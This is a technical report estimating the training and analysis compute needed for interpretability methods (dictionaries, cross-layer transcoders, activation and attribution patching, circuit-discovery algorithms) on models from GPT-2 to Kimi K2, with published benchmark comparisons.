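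The widest of these dictionaries, for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, date from 2024. More recent work, including that by Koriagin and colleagues and by Zaher and colleagues, has focused on data requirements and the limits of scaling. Training a dictionary on K2 at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 run, with 16.8 million latents and 40 billion tokens, would take 5.8 × 10²² FLOP with dense arithmetic, or 1.9 percent of K2's pre-training compute. At 0.4 petaflop/s per GPU, this is 40,000 GPU-hours, or $80,000 at $2 an hour. Sparse kernels could reduce the compute to about a sixth. The dictionary would have 241 billion weights, seven times as many as K2 applies to each token, and would cover one of the model's 61 layers.

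## Covering every layer with dictionaries

A dictionary on one layer can show that a model represents a concept there, but not how the model arrived at the concept or what it does with it next. For example, when Gemma 2 2B reads "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas become active first, followed by latents that promote the word "Austin" (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., *The Circuits Research Landscape*, 2025). Someone with a dictionary on a single middle layer might find the Texas latents, but could not connect them to Dallas or Austin. Lieberum and colleagues built Gemma Scope to cover every layer because they considered full coverage essential for studying circuits.

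Researchers who trace computations mostly use transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A transcoder replaces the model's MLP, whereas with SAEs the MLP still mixes the activations nonlinearly between one SAE and the next. If every layer has a transcoder and the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a replacement model. A layer without a transcoder would leave a gap in every path through it.

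### One dictionary per layer

If every layer gets its own dictionary, the training formula for one layer, 12dFT, still applies, with F now counting the latents in all the layers together. Suppose each layer has r latents for every dimension of the residual stream. Then F = rdL, and the total is 12rd²LT. Since a standard dense transformer has about 12Ld² parameters, this is simply rNT. Dividing by the 6ND FLOP of pre-training gives

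share of pre-training compute ≈ rT / 6D

A dictionary suite with the same number of latents per dimension takes the same share of training compute on a small model as on a large one, provided that the two models train on the same number of tokens and so do the two suites. For Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents per layer and 8 billion tokens, this rule gives 0.6 percent of training compute. Summing the layers directly gives 0.43 percent, because Gemma has more parameters than 12Ld².

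An academic group can train small suites of dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 hours on H200 GPUs.

Gemma Scope took far more compute because it covered so many sites, widths and levels of sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3. In its announcement, Google DeepMind put it at about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Twenty percent of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 14 percent of the 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Gemma 2 9B.

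The published list of sites, widths and token counts has about 450 entries, and the release contains over 2,000 dictionaries, so each entry has on average between four and five versions with different sparsity. Summing the single-layer formula, 12dFT, over all the dictionaries gives about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or four-fifths of the reported total. Trial runs and unreleased dictionaries could easily account for the rest.

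About half of that sum went to the 131,072-latent dictionaries at all 126 sites of the 9B model. Another 30 percent, assuming every entry has the same number of versions, went to the million-latent dictionaries, which cover only six sites. A team that wants full coverage can therefore save a lot of compute by not training the widest dictionaries.

Since then, companies have extended full coverage to larger models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has 544 sparse autoencoders, two for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models. The largest dense model in the suite has 27 billion parameters and 64 layers. One of its two sets of dictionaries has 54 billion weights in total, twice as many as the model.

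For the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with more than a trillion parameters in total. Google has not published how much compute this took. If each dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens, as most in the first suite did, training a trillion parameters with dense arithmetic would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The second suite may therefore have taken about as much compute as the first, while using five times the storage.

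### Cross-layer transcoders

Separate transcoders often have latents for the same concept in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path through separate transcoders in which every latent represented Copenhagen. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced this path with latents in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. On another analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

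The shorter paths require more weights. A latent that reads at layer ℓ has one encoder vector of length d, plus a decoder vector for each of the L − ℓ + 1 layers it can write to. If every layer has the same number of latents, the average is (L+1)/2 decoder vectors per latent. At 6 FLOP per weight per token,

CLT training compute = 6 · F · d · (1 + (L+1)/2) · T

where F is again the total across all layers. In terms of matrices, a CLT needs L encoders and L(L+1)/2 decoders. The documentation of *decode clt*, an open training library, gives 12 encoders and 78 decoders for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Gemma 2 9B would need 42 encoders and 903 decoders, and Kimi K2 would need 61 and 1,891.

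With the same number of latents, a CLT takes (L+3)/4 times as much compute as separate transcoders, or 11 times for Gemma and 16 times for K2. If the number of latents per layer stays fixed, F also grows with L, so compute grows with L². The table applies the formulas to 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 | K2 relative to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
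| Transcoder on one layer | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 |
| Separate transcoders on all layers | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 |
| CLT | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 8.8 × 10²¹ | 4.1 |

These dictionaries are all narrow, with fewer than five latents per dimension on K2, so even the CLT takes only 0.3 percent of K2's pre-training compute.

We can check the formula against the estimates Ameisen and colleagues published for two larger CLTs. The 2B model has a width of 2,304 and 2.6 billion parameters, and the Gemma Team trained it on 2 trillion tokens.

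| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Total latents | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens for the CLT | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Vectors per latent | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| CLT weights | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| Compute from the formula | 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Compute estimated by Ameisen and colleagues | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Their estimate in H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 |
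| Their estimate as a share of pre-training | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The formula is about 5 percent too high in both cases. The encoders account for about two percentage points of that gap. Their inputs are activations of a frozen model, so training can skip the gradient for those inputs and use 4 FLOP per encoder weight instead of 6.

At $2 per GPU-hour, training the larger CLT would cost less than $8,000, but it would not fit on a small cluster. The CLT has 44 times as many weights as Gemma 2 9B, and training needs four numbers for each weight. At 16 bits per number, that takes 3.2 TB, which requires 41 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, before counting activations.

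The shares of 1 to 2 percent also depend on modest dictionary sizes, since five million latents is only about 119,000 per layer. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million latents and used about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic doesn't disclose Haiku's architecture, but a CLT of that size would take 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP on Gemma 2 9B, or 53 percent of the model's pre-training compute, and 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP on K2, or 22 percent. The share is lower on K2 because Moonshot AI used much more compute to train it.

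Even that CLT had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, with an average of 235 latents active on each token. The largest CLT for a smaller research model with 18 layers had 10 million latents and an error of 11.5 percent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran that model with the CLT in place of its MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They had picked prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on easier text. But errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, and a CLT trains only on inputs from the original model.

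### Open CLTs so far

CLTs for open models have been much smaller than Anthropic's. Draye and colleagues used CLT-Forge to train one on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents for each of the model's 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. They describe CLT-Forge as the first open-source code for training a CLT on a model of that size, though Lindsey and colleagues had already reported results from CLTs on the same model.

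This CLT has 20 billion weights, so the formula gives 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At half of an H100's peak speed, which Anthropic's estimates assume, the run would have taken about 20 GPU-hours, but it took 136. At the actual speed of this run, the CLT for Gemma 2 9B would need about 26,000 GPU-hours instead of 3,844, and a cautious budget should lie between the two.

At Google, McDougall and colleagues stopped at about the same scale, training CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five sizes, up to 27 billion, they trained crosscoders on four layers, about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through the model. Each latent reads at one of these four layers and writes to that layer and any later ones among the four, so it has 2.5 decoder vectors on average. In a full CLT on the 62-layer 27B model, each latent would need an average of 31.5.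 In December 2025, bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* added CLTs for Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

The largest open effort so far is *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), which trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on Qwen3-8B-Base and released weights. The largest CLT has 32,768 latents in each of the model's 36 layers. Because the model's width is 4,096, this CLT has 94 billion weights, nearly 12 times as many as the model. Training it took 3.2 billion tokens, and it left 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

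Reducing that error by adding latents would take a lot of compute. Zhuo and colleagues found that unexplained variance fell in proportion to m^−0.16, where m is the number of latents per layer, so doubling m reduces the error by about 11 percent. Halving the error would take 76 times as many latents, if the trend they measured between 8,192 and 32,768 latents continued that far. They say the cost of large training runs kept them from scaling further.

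### Reducing the cost

Sparse kernels save much more compute on a CLT than on an ordinary dictionary, because nearly all of a CLT's weights are in its decoders and only the active latents need to be decoded. Computing every latent's score still takes 2dF FLOP per token, but the decoding compute, which grew with the square of the depth, almost disappears. McDougall and colleagues report that with sparse kernels their effective FLOP grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

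Zhuo and colleagues report that their dense training step takes 1.1 trillion FLOP per token, about twice what the formula gives, because a second objective that revives dead latents runs the decoders again. The sparse step takes 20 billion, or 56 times less. But on 128 GPUs, the time per step fell only from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds, a factor of 2.9. Each GPU's average speed dropped from 68 teraflop/s to 3.5, because the GPUs spent most of their time fetching weights from memory and exchanging data.

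If each of those steps processed one batch of 8,192 tokens, the run took about 4,900 GPU-hours instead of 14,200. As with Goodfire's harvest from K2, measured GPU time is a safer basis for a budget than FLOP counts.

With training this sparse, running the language model is also a large part of the compute. Running Qwen3-8B on one token takes 16 billion FLOP, and training the CLT on one token takes 20 billion. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most 512 tokens from each text, so they ran the model on more tokens than they trained on. They generated activations during training, which avoided having to store them all. The MLP inputs and outputs of all 36 layers for 3.2 billion tokens would take up 1.9 petabytes at 16 bits, while their buffer of 163,840 tokens takes up 97 GB.

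The activation function affects how easy sparse kernels are to use. In a JumpReLU dictionary, the number of active latents varies from token to token and is often high early in training. Draye and colleagues found that sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding for their Llama dictionary only below about 100 active latents. CLT-Forge monitors this number and switches to sparse decoding when it falls far enough, which happened about a third of the way through the run. Ameisen and colleagues note that JumpReLU training also sends some gradient to inactive latents, which a sparse kernel would drop. They thought this might not matter but had not tested it.

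Zhuo and colleagues avoid both problems by pooling the latents from all 36 layers and keeping exactly the 360 strongest for each token, so layers that are hard to reconstruct can use more latents. Fixing the number also saves trial runs, since researchers using JumpReLU can't set it directly and may have to repeat a long run to reach their target. When Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active latents with JumpReLU, they ended up with 452, and the run had a higher error and left 41 percent of its latents dead.

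A large CLT has to be split across GPUs, usually by giving each GPU some of the latents. Each GPU then computes a partial reconstruction of every layer's output, and the GPUs have to add these together. For Qwen3-8B, each partial reconstruction contains 36 × 4,096, or about 147,000, numbers per token. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that a CLT uses L times as much network bandwidth per GPU as separate transcoders do, even though each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic.

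They suggested a different layout, which Zhuo and colleagues have built. Each GPU still holds the encoder weights for its own share of the latents, but it holds the decoder weights for only a slice of the output dimensions. The GPUs exchange the values and positions of the 360 active latents, and each one then computes its own slice of the reconstruction. The new layout cut communication time by two-thirds.

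McDougall and colleagues also report saving training time, though not how much, by starting from single-layer dictionaries they already had. Joining these produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers had latents for the same concept. So they went through the layers in order, and each time they kept a latent, they marked the most similar latent in every later layer as already covered. They started training with many active latents and reduced the number over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder they tracked during training, the decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer dictionaries already contained much of what the crosscoder needed.

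None of these techniques reduces the number of weights. The *decode clt* library can do so by sharing decoder weights, but when Lindsey and colleagues tested shared weights on GPT-2, the resulting CLTs did no better than ordinary ones. Another low-compute alternative, adding a direct linear connection to each separate transcoder, lowered the reconstruction error but did not produce better circuits on GPT-2.

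### Whether CLTs are worth the extra compute

A CLT takes more compute per latent than separate transcoders do, so comparing them at the same width is unfair. Ameisen and colleagues compared them at equal training compute and found that CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others, even without sparse kernels. A CLT needs far fewer latents to reach the same performance, which offsets the extra compute per latent.

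Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, using CLTs and separate transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters. They gave the separate transcoders four times as many latents, close to the 3.75 times that the (L+3)/4 rule requires for 12 layers. The CLTs generally scored higher, though not dramatically, on replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the model's output passes only through latents rather than through reconstruction errors.

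Both comparisons used shallow models. A CLT latent takes 3.75 times as much arithmetic and memory as an ordinary one on GPT-2 and 16 times as much on K2, so a CLT on K2 would break even only if it needed one-sixteenth as many latents. A deeper model may well repeat each concept in more layers, which would help the CLT, but nobody has published a comparison at that depth. Sparse kernels would remove most of the difference in arithmetic but not the difference in memory.

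The more serious objection is that a CLT can reproduce the output of each layer without following the steps the model used. Suppose a model uses feature A to compute B in one layer, then uses B to compute C in a later one. A CLT can learn a latent for A that writes both B and C directly. This reconstructs every layer correctly with one active latent instead of two, so training for sparsity favours it. The resulting graph would show the model going straight from A to C, which could lead a researcher to conclude that the model recalled a memorised answer when it had worked through the problem.

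Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their Copenhagen example. In the separate transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other in turn, but the CLT's graph shows none of these interactions. If the original model does work this way, the CLT misrepresents it.

The Qwen3 results show how heavily a CLT can rely on early layers. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active latents per token and layer 36 only 0.9, which Zhuo and colleagues explain by noting that earlier latents partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. It is unclear from the counts alone whether this reflects real repetition across layers, which CLTs are supposed to merge, or steps that the CLT has skipped.

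Training a larger CLT may not help. To test whether their replacement models worked like the originals, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew over later layers. The match was slightly worse with larger dictionaries. Researchers who want to claim that a model skips a step should therefore check the claim with separate transcoders and with interventions on the original model. On a deep model, the transcoders add only a few percent to the compute needed for a CLT.

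### Would finding every feature take more compute than training?

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues judged that finding all the features in all the layers of a model would take more compute than training it. They studied Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size is not public, so their judgement can't be checked on that model, but it can be tested on K2.

Training a dictionary on one layer of K2, at the scale of the largest that OpenAI trained on a single layer of GPT-4, would take 1.9 percent of K2's pre-training compute. Training one on each of K2's 61 layers would take 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.2 times the pre-training compute. The judgement therefore holds at this scale with the dense arithmetic that was common in 2024. Ideal sparse kernels would reduce the total to about 20 percent of pre-training compute.

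Together, those dictionaries would have about a billion latents, but we have no reason to think they would contain every feature. If the model had ten times that many features, and the number of training tokens had to grow in proportion, the compute would rise a hundredfold, to about 20 times the pre-training compute even with sparse kernels. The judgement is plausible but can't be confirmed, because nobody knows how many features a model has or how to tell when a dictionary contains them all.

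The weakest assumption here is that each layer needs its own complete dictionary. If most features persist through many layers, a CLT or crosscoder could represent each one once. That would save a lot of arithmetic, but memory would still be a problem. A CLT with a billion latents on K2 would have about 230 trillion weights, which would fill nearly 6,000 GPUs at 16 bits each. To fit in the same memory as the separate dictionaries, the CLT would have to represent the same features with about 64 million latents.

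## Finding circuits by patching and by gradients

Researchers can also trace a behaviour through a model's own attention heads and MLPs, without training a dictionary. They then use compute for each question they investigate instead of for a one-off training run. The amount depends mainly on how many parts of the model they test one at a time.

### Patching one component at a time

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a good language model predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI, and it is one of the most common tests for circuit-finding methods. To find the components behind the prediction, a researcher writes a corrupted prompt with a different right answer, for example by swapping the names. The researcher also chooses a metric, such as the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong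 one (the logit difference). Activation patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved corrupted value.
4. Record how far the metric moved.

If the metric moves a lot, the prediction depends on that component. Steps 3 and 4 have to be repeated for every component and every pair of prompts. They also have to be repeated for every position if the researcher wants to know at which word the component matters. So

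patched forward passes = prompt pairs × components × positions

Patching a component at all positions at once removes the last factor. Each pass takes 2N FLOP per token. Nothing before the patched layer changes, so a pass can start there, which saves about half the compute on average. The figures below ignore that saving.

Testing every neuron at every position quickly becomes impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion such tests for a single 1,024-token prompt on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Running them all would take 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about two-thirds of the compute used to train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens.

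### Why connections cost more than components

A list of important components doesn't show which ones pass information to which. To find out, researchers patch the edges between components. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can replace one head's output in the input of one later head while every other component still receives the original output.

In the usual way of counting, each head has three inputs (for its query, key and value) and each MLP has one. Each input can receive an edge from the embedding and from every head and MLP before it. Nearly all the edges run into heads, so with H heads in each of L layers,

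edges ≈ 3HL × HL/2 = 1.5(HL)²

The exact counts are:

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 9B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × heads per layer | 12 × 12 | 42 × 16 | 61 × 64 |
| Heads and MLPs | 156 | 714 | 3,965 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 720,658 | 22,976,993 |
| FLOP to patch every head and MLP | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| FLOP to patch every edge | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²² |

The last two rows assume 100 prompt pairs of 100 tokens each, with each patch applied at all positions at once. K2 has 25 times as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small but 707 times as many edges.

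CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, provides a check on the counting. The same method gives 3,877,661 edges, while *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) lists 3,872,820. The difference is exactly the number of edges that leave the embedding, so the paper's count seems to exclude them.

Other counting conventions would change the totals. Gemma 2 9B shares each key and value between two heads, and counting each shared key and value once would lower its edge count by about a third. For K2, the table treats all the experts in a layer as one MLP. Giving each expert its own node would raise the count to about 460 million.

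At the speed Goodfire measured when collecting activations from K2, patching every head and MLP would take 47 minutes on one eight-GPU server. Patching every edge would take about 36,000 GPU-hours to answer only one question, nearly as much as the 40,000 estimated above for a dictionary of 16.8 million latents on one layer.

### The ACDC search

Patching edges one at a time scores each edge separately, but the edges in a circuit have to work together. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges cumulatively. It works backwards from the output. At each component, it cuts one incoming edge by sending the corrupted activation through it, then runs the model with all previously removed edges also cut. It compares the resulting predictions with the full model's using KL divergence,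 a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the cut raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended on the metric, the threshold and sometimes the order in which it tested edges, and it tended to miss components that work against the right answer.

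ACDC evaluates the model at most once per candidate edge, and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads. It can skip the edges into a component whose outgoing edges have all been removed. The tests have to run in sequence, because each depends on which edges have already been removed. On K2, each test would take 0.7 seconds to run the 100 prompts on one server, so 23 million tests would take 190 days. Adding servers would speed up each test but wouldn't reduce the number of tests, and trying another threshold would mean starting again.

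### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces all these separate runs with a linear estimate. Let n be a component's activation on the clean prompt, n′ its activation on the corrupted prompt, and m the metric. The first-order Taylor expansion of m around n is

m(n′) ≈ m(n) + (n′ − n) · g

where g is the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation on the clean run. The estimated effect of the patch is therefore (n′ − n) · g. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives n′ for every component, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives every n, and one backward pass gives every g.

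With frozen weights, the three passes take 6N FLOP per token, the same as three forward passes, regardless of how many components the model has. For the 100 prompt pairs on K2, the total is 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 1/1,300 of what patching every head and MLP takes.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores an edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. This requires no further passes, but each edge requires a dot product of length d for each token.

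On small models these dot products add little compute. On K2 they take 3.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, more than the 2.0 × 10¹¹ for the three passes, because the number of edges has grown much faster than the number of active parameters. In total, scoring every edge on K2 takes about as much compute as eight forward passes, while exact patching would take almost three million times as much.

EAP works with fewer metrics than ACDC. The KL divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. EAP therefore needs a metric such as the logit difference.

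### When the straight line fails

The estimate is good only if the metric changes roughly in a straight line between the clean and corrupted activations. Attention often violates this. When only one token's score changes, the weight that a head places on that token is

a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s measures how far the token's score exceeds the others'. Suppose a component affects the metric only through this weight, and the metric is 10a. The table compares a case in which the head divides its attention with one in which it attends almost entirely to one token.

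| | Divided attention | Saturated attention |
|---|---|---|
| s, clean → corrupted | 0.5 → 0 | 8 → −2 |
| Attention weight | 0.622 → 0.500 | 0.9997 → 0.119 |
| True change in the metric | −1.22 | −8.80 |
| Gradient at the clean score | 2.35 | 0.0034 |
| Estimated change | −1.18 | −0.034 |

With divided attention, the estimate is off by 4 percent. In the saturated case, the curve is almost flat at the clean score, so the gradient there does not reflect the steep drop further along. The estimate is about 260 times too small, which would put the component far down any ranking.

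Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with this problem in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They also found a different kind of miss, which occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

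### Repairs and their extra passes

Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method, AtP*, that deals with each problem separately. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the example above, the attention weight changes by −0.88 and the gradient with respect to it is 10, so the estimate becomes −8.80, which is exact. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

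To detect effects that cancel each other out, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer can remove one of two opposing effects and reveal the other. This adds 42 backward passes on Gemma 2 9B and 61 on K2, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues found that this step helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

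Integrated gradients average the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the saturated example, taking the gradient at scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives an estimate of −7.5, much closer to the true −8.8. Taking it only at 3 and 8 gives −2.3. (In a real model the points are evenly spaced in the input, so the attention score won't move in equal steps.)

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this to edges as EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Two steps gave a poor circuit on the number-comparison task, but any number above two worked well. They settled on five, which makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP. A variant that interpolates each layer's activations separately, instead of the input, needs five steps for every layer, or 305 forward and backward passes on K2.

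*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass without adding any passes. It treats the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and part of each activation function as constants. The remaining computation is closer to linear, so the propagated values are less noisy than ordinary gradients.

They compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the other models they tested, up to Qwen2-7B, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. But because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it can't detect an effect that works only by changing where a head attends. In the saturated example it would give a score of zero. AtP* seems a better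 choice for behaviours that depend on where heads attend.

### How good are the resulting circuits?

A method can estimate the effects of individual patches badly and still find a good circuit. Syed and colleagues found that, on a small model, EAP's scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects. Yet across three tasks, EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits earlier researchers had found by hand. EAP-IG also finds circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, although its scores approximate exact patching poorly.

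Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested the circuits themselves. They replaced everything outside a circuit with corrupted activations and measured how much of the model's logit difference survived. They did this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and averaged the distance from the full model's behaviour. A score of 0 is perfect. These are some of the results on IOI and on the harder questions from ARC, a set of school science questions:

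| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
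| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues ran exact edge patching only on the two smallest models because it took too long on the others. It still performed much worse than the gradient methods on Qwen. They suggest this may be because they could only run it on fewer examples. Exact patching also measures each edge's effect while all the others are intact, which may not predict the effect of cutting thousands at once.

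EAP-IG with interpolated inputs performed best on average, but its advantage over plain EAP disappeared on Llama. Component-level circuits performed much worse than edge-level ones. Including a head in a component-level circuit also includes all its outgoing edges, whether or not they are useful. Exact patching of K2's components takes less than an hour, but the resulting circuits may have the same weakness.

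More compute can help in other ways. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did removing edges whose contributions were unstable. Each gradient method takes only a few passes, so running several is practical even on a large model.

Bhaskar and colleagues judged EAP much less favourably. They tested GPT-2 small on IOI sentences from 30 templates and limited each circuit to about 3.4 percent of the edges. Their own method, Edge Pruning, learns a number between 0 and 1 for each edge, which sets how much of the clean signal passes through. Training pushes most of these numbers to zero. All the runs used one H100.

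| Method | Time, 200 examples | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | not run | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

Guessing between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so the EAP circuit was very poor by this measure. The difference in metrics probably explains much of the disagreement with MIB. A circuit can preserve the difference between two names' scores while distorting the probabilities of every other word, and only KL divergence penalises that. Researchers can use EAP to study why a model prefers one answer to another, but they may need to train the edges jointly to find a circuit that reproduces the model's whole prediction.

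The accuracy of the gradient estimate also varies between models in ways that are hard to predict. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) used attribution patching to pick layers in two robot-control models, then checked those layers with exact patching. The two methods agreed closely on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5.

All the language models in these tests are dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, gradient estimates have another source of error, because a patch can change which experts the router selects, while the gradient is calculated with that selection fixed. Nobody has measured how often this matters in a model like K2, so a gradient search on one would need more checking than you would expect from the published results.

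### Why gradients strain very large models

A gradient search on K2 needs few FLOP but a lot of memory. Running the backward pass on all 100 prompts in one batch would need about 175 GB for intermediate results, using the earlier count of 20 stored vectors per layer. Running a few prompts at a time solves this. Recomputing results layer by layer saves more memory but adds roughly one forward pass.

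Edge methods need more memory. A simple implementation of EAP keeps each component's output as a separate vector of width d until the backward pass has used it. On K2, each token then requires 3,966 vectors, including the embedding. These take up 57 MB, compared with 14 kB for a single residual stream vector. Software can reduce this by storing the heads' outputs in a more compact form and expanding them only when it computes the scores.

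Weights are a bigger obstacle. K2 Thinking fits on eight 80 GB GPUs only because its experts have 4-bit weights. A backward pass has to multiply by the same weights, but the fast 4-bit routines written for inference generally support only the forward pass. The simplest workaround is to expand the weights to 16 bits, which takes 2.1 TB and at least 26 such GPUs before counting activations. Custom code could expand one layer at a time, but someone would have to write and test it.

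Inference servers such as vLLM run only the forward pass, so they can't compute gradients. To get gradients, researchers have to load the model in training software, which handles large mixture-of-experts models less efficiently, and confirm that its outputs match the server's. Exact patching only requires overwriting activations, so researchers can run it on the server.

The most detailed hardware figures for a large search come from running Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B. The method gives every edge its own weight, so it has to keep the outputs of all earlier components separate instead of adding them into one residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100s and 600 GB of CPU memory for about 35 hours per circuit, even though they recomputed intermediate results to save memory and trained on sequences of at most 72 tokens.

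That is 1,120 GPU-hours. The 6,000 training steps took about 21 seconds each at a batch size of one, so the GPUs must have spent nearly all their time on something other than arithmetic. If the time grew in proportion to total weights, one circuit on K2 would take about 90,000 GPU-hours. This crude extrapolation suggests that the method would need much better software to be usable at that scale.

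Learned masks generally have a similar problem. Mueller and colleagues dropped theirs for the larger models because it needed too much memory, not because it took too long to run.

### The largest models so far

Exact patching of components reached a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, in 2023. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the text of an answer to its letter. They report that activation patching scaled naturally to Chinchilla and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produce the letter.

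The researchers had enough compute for the study, but understanding those heads was harder than finding them. Some heads seemed to represent an item's position in a list, such as third, but this explanation worked only partly when the researchers replaced the usual labels A to D with random ones.

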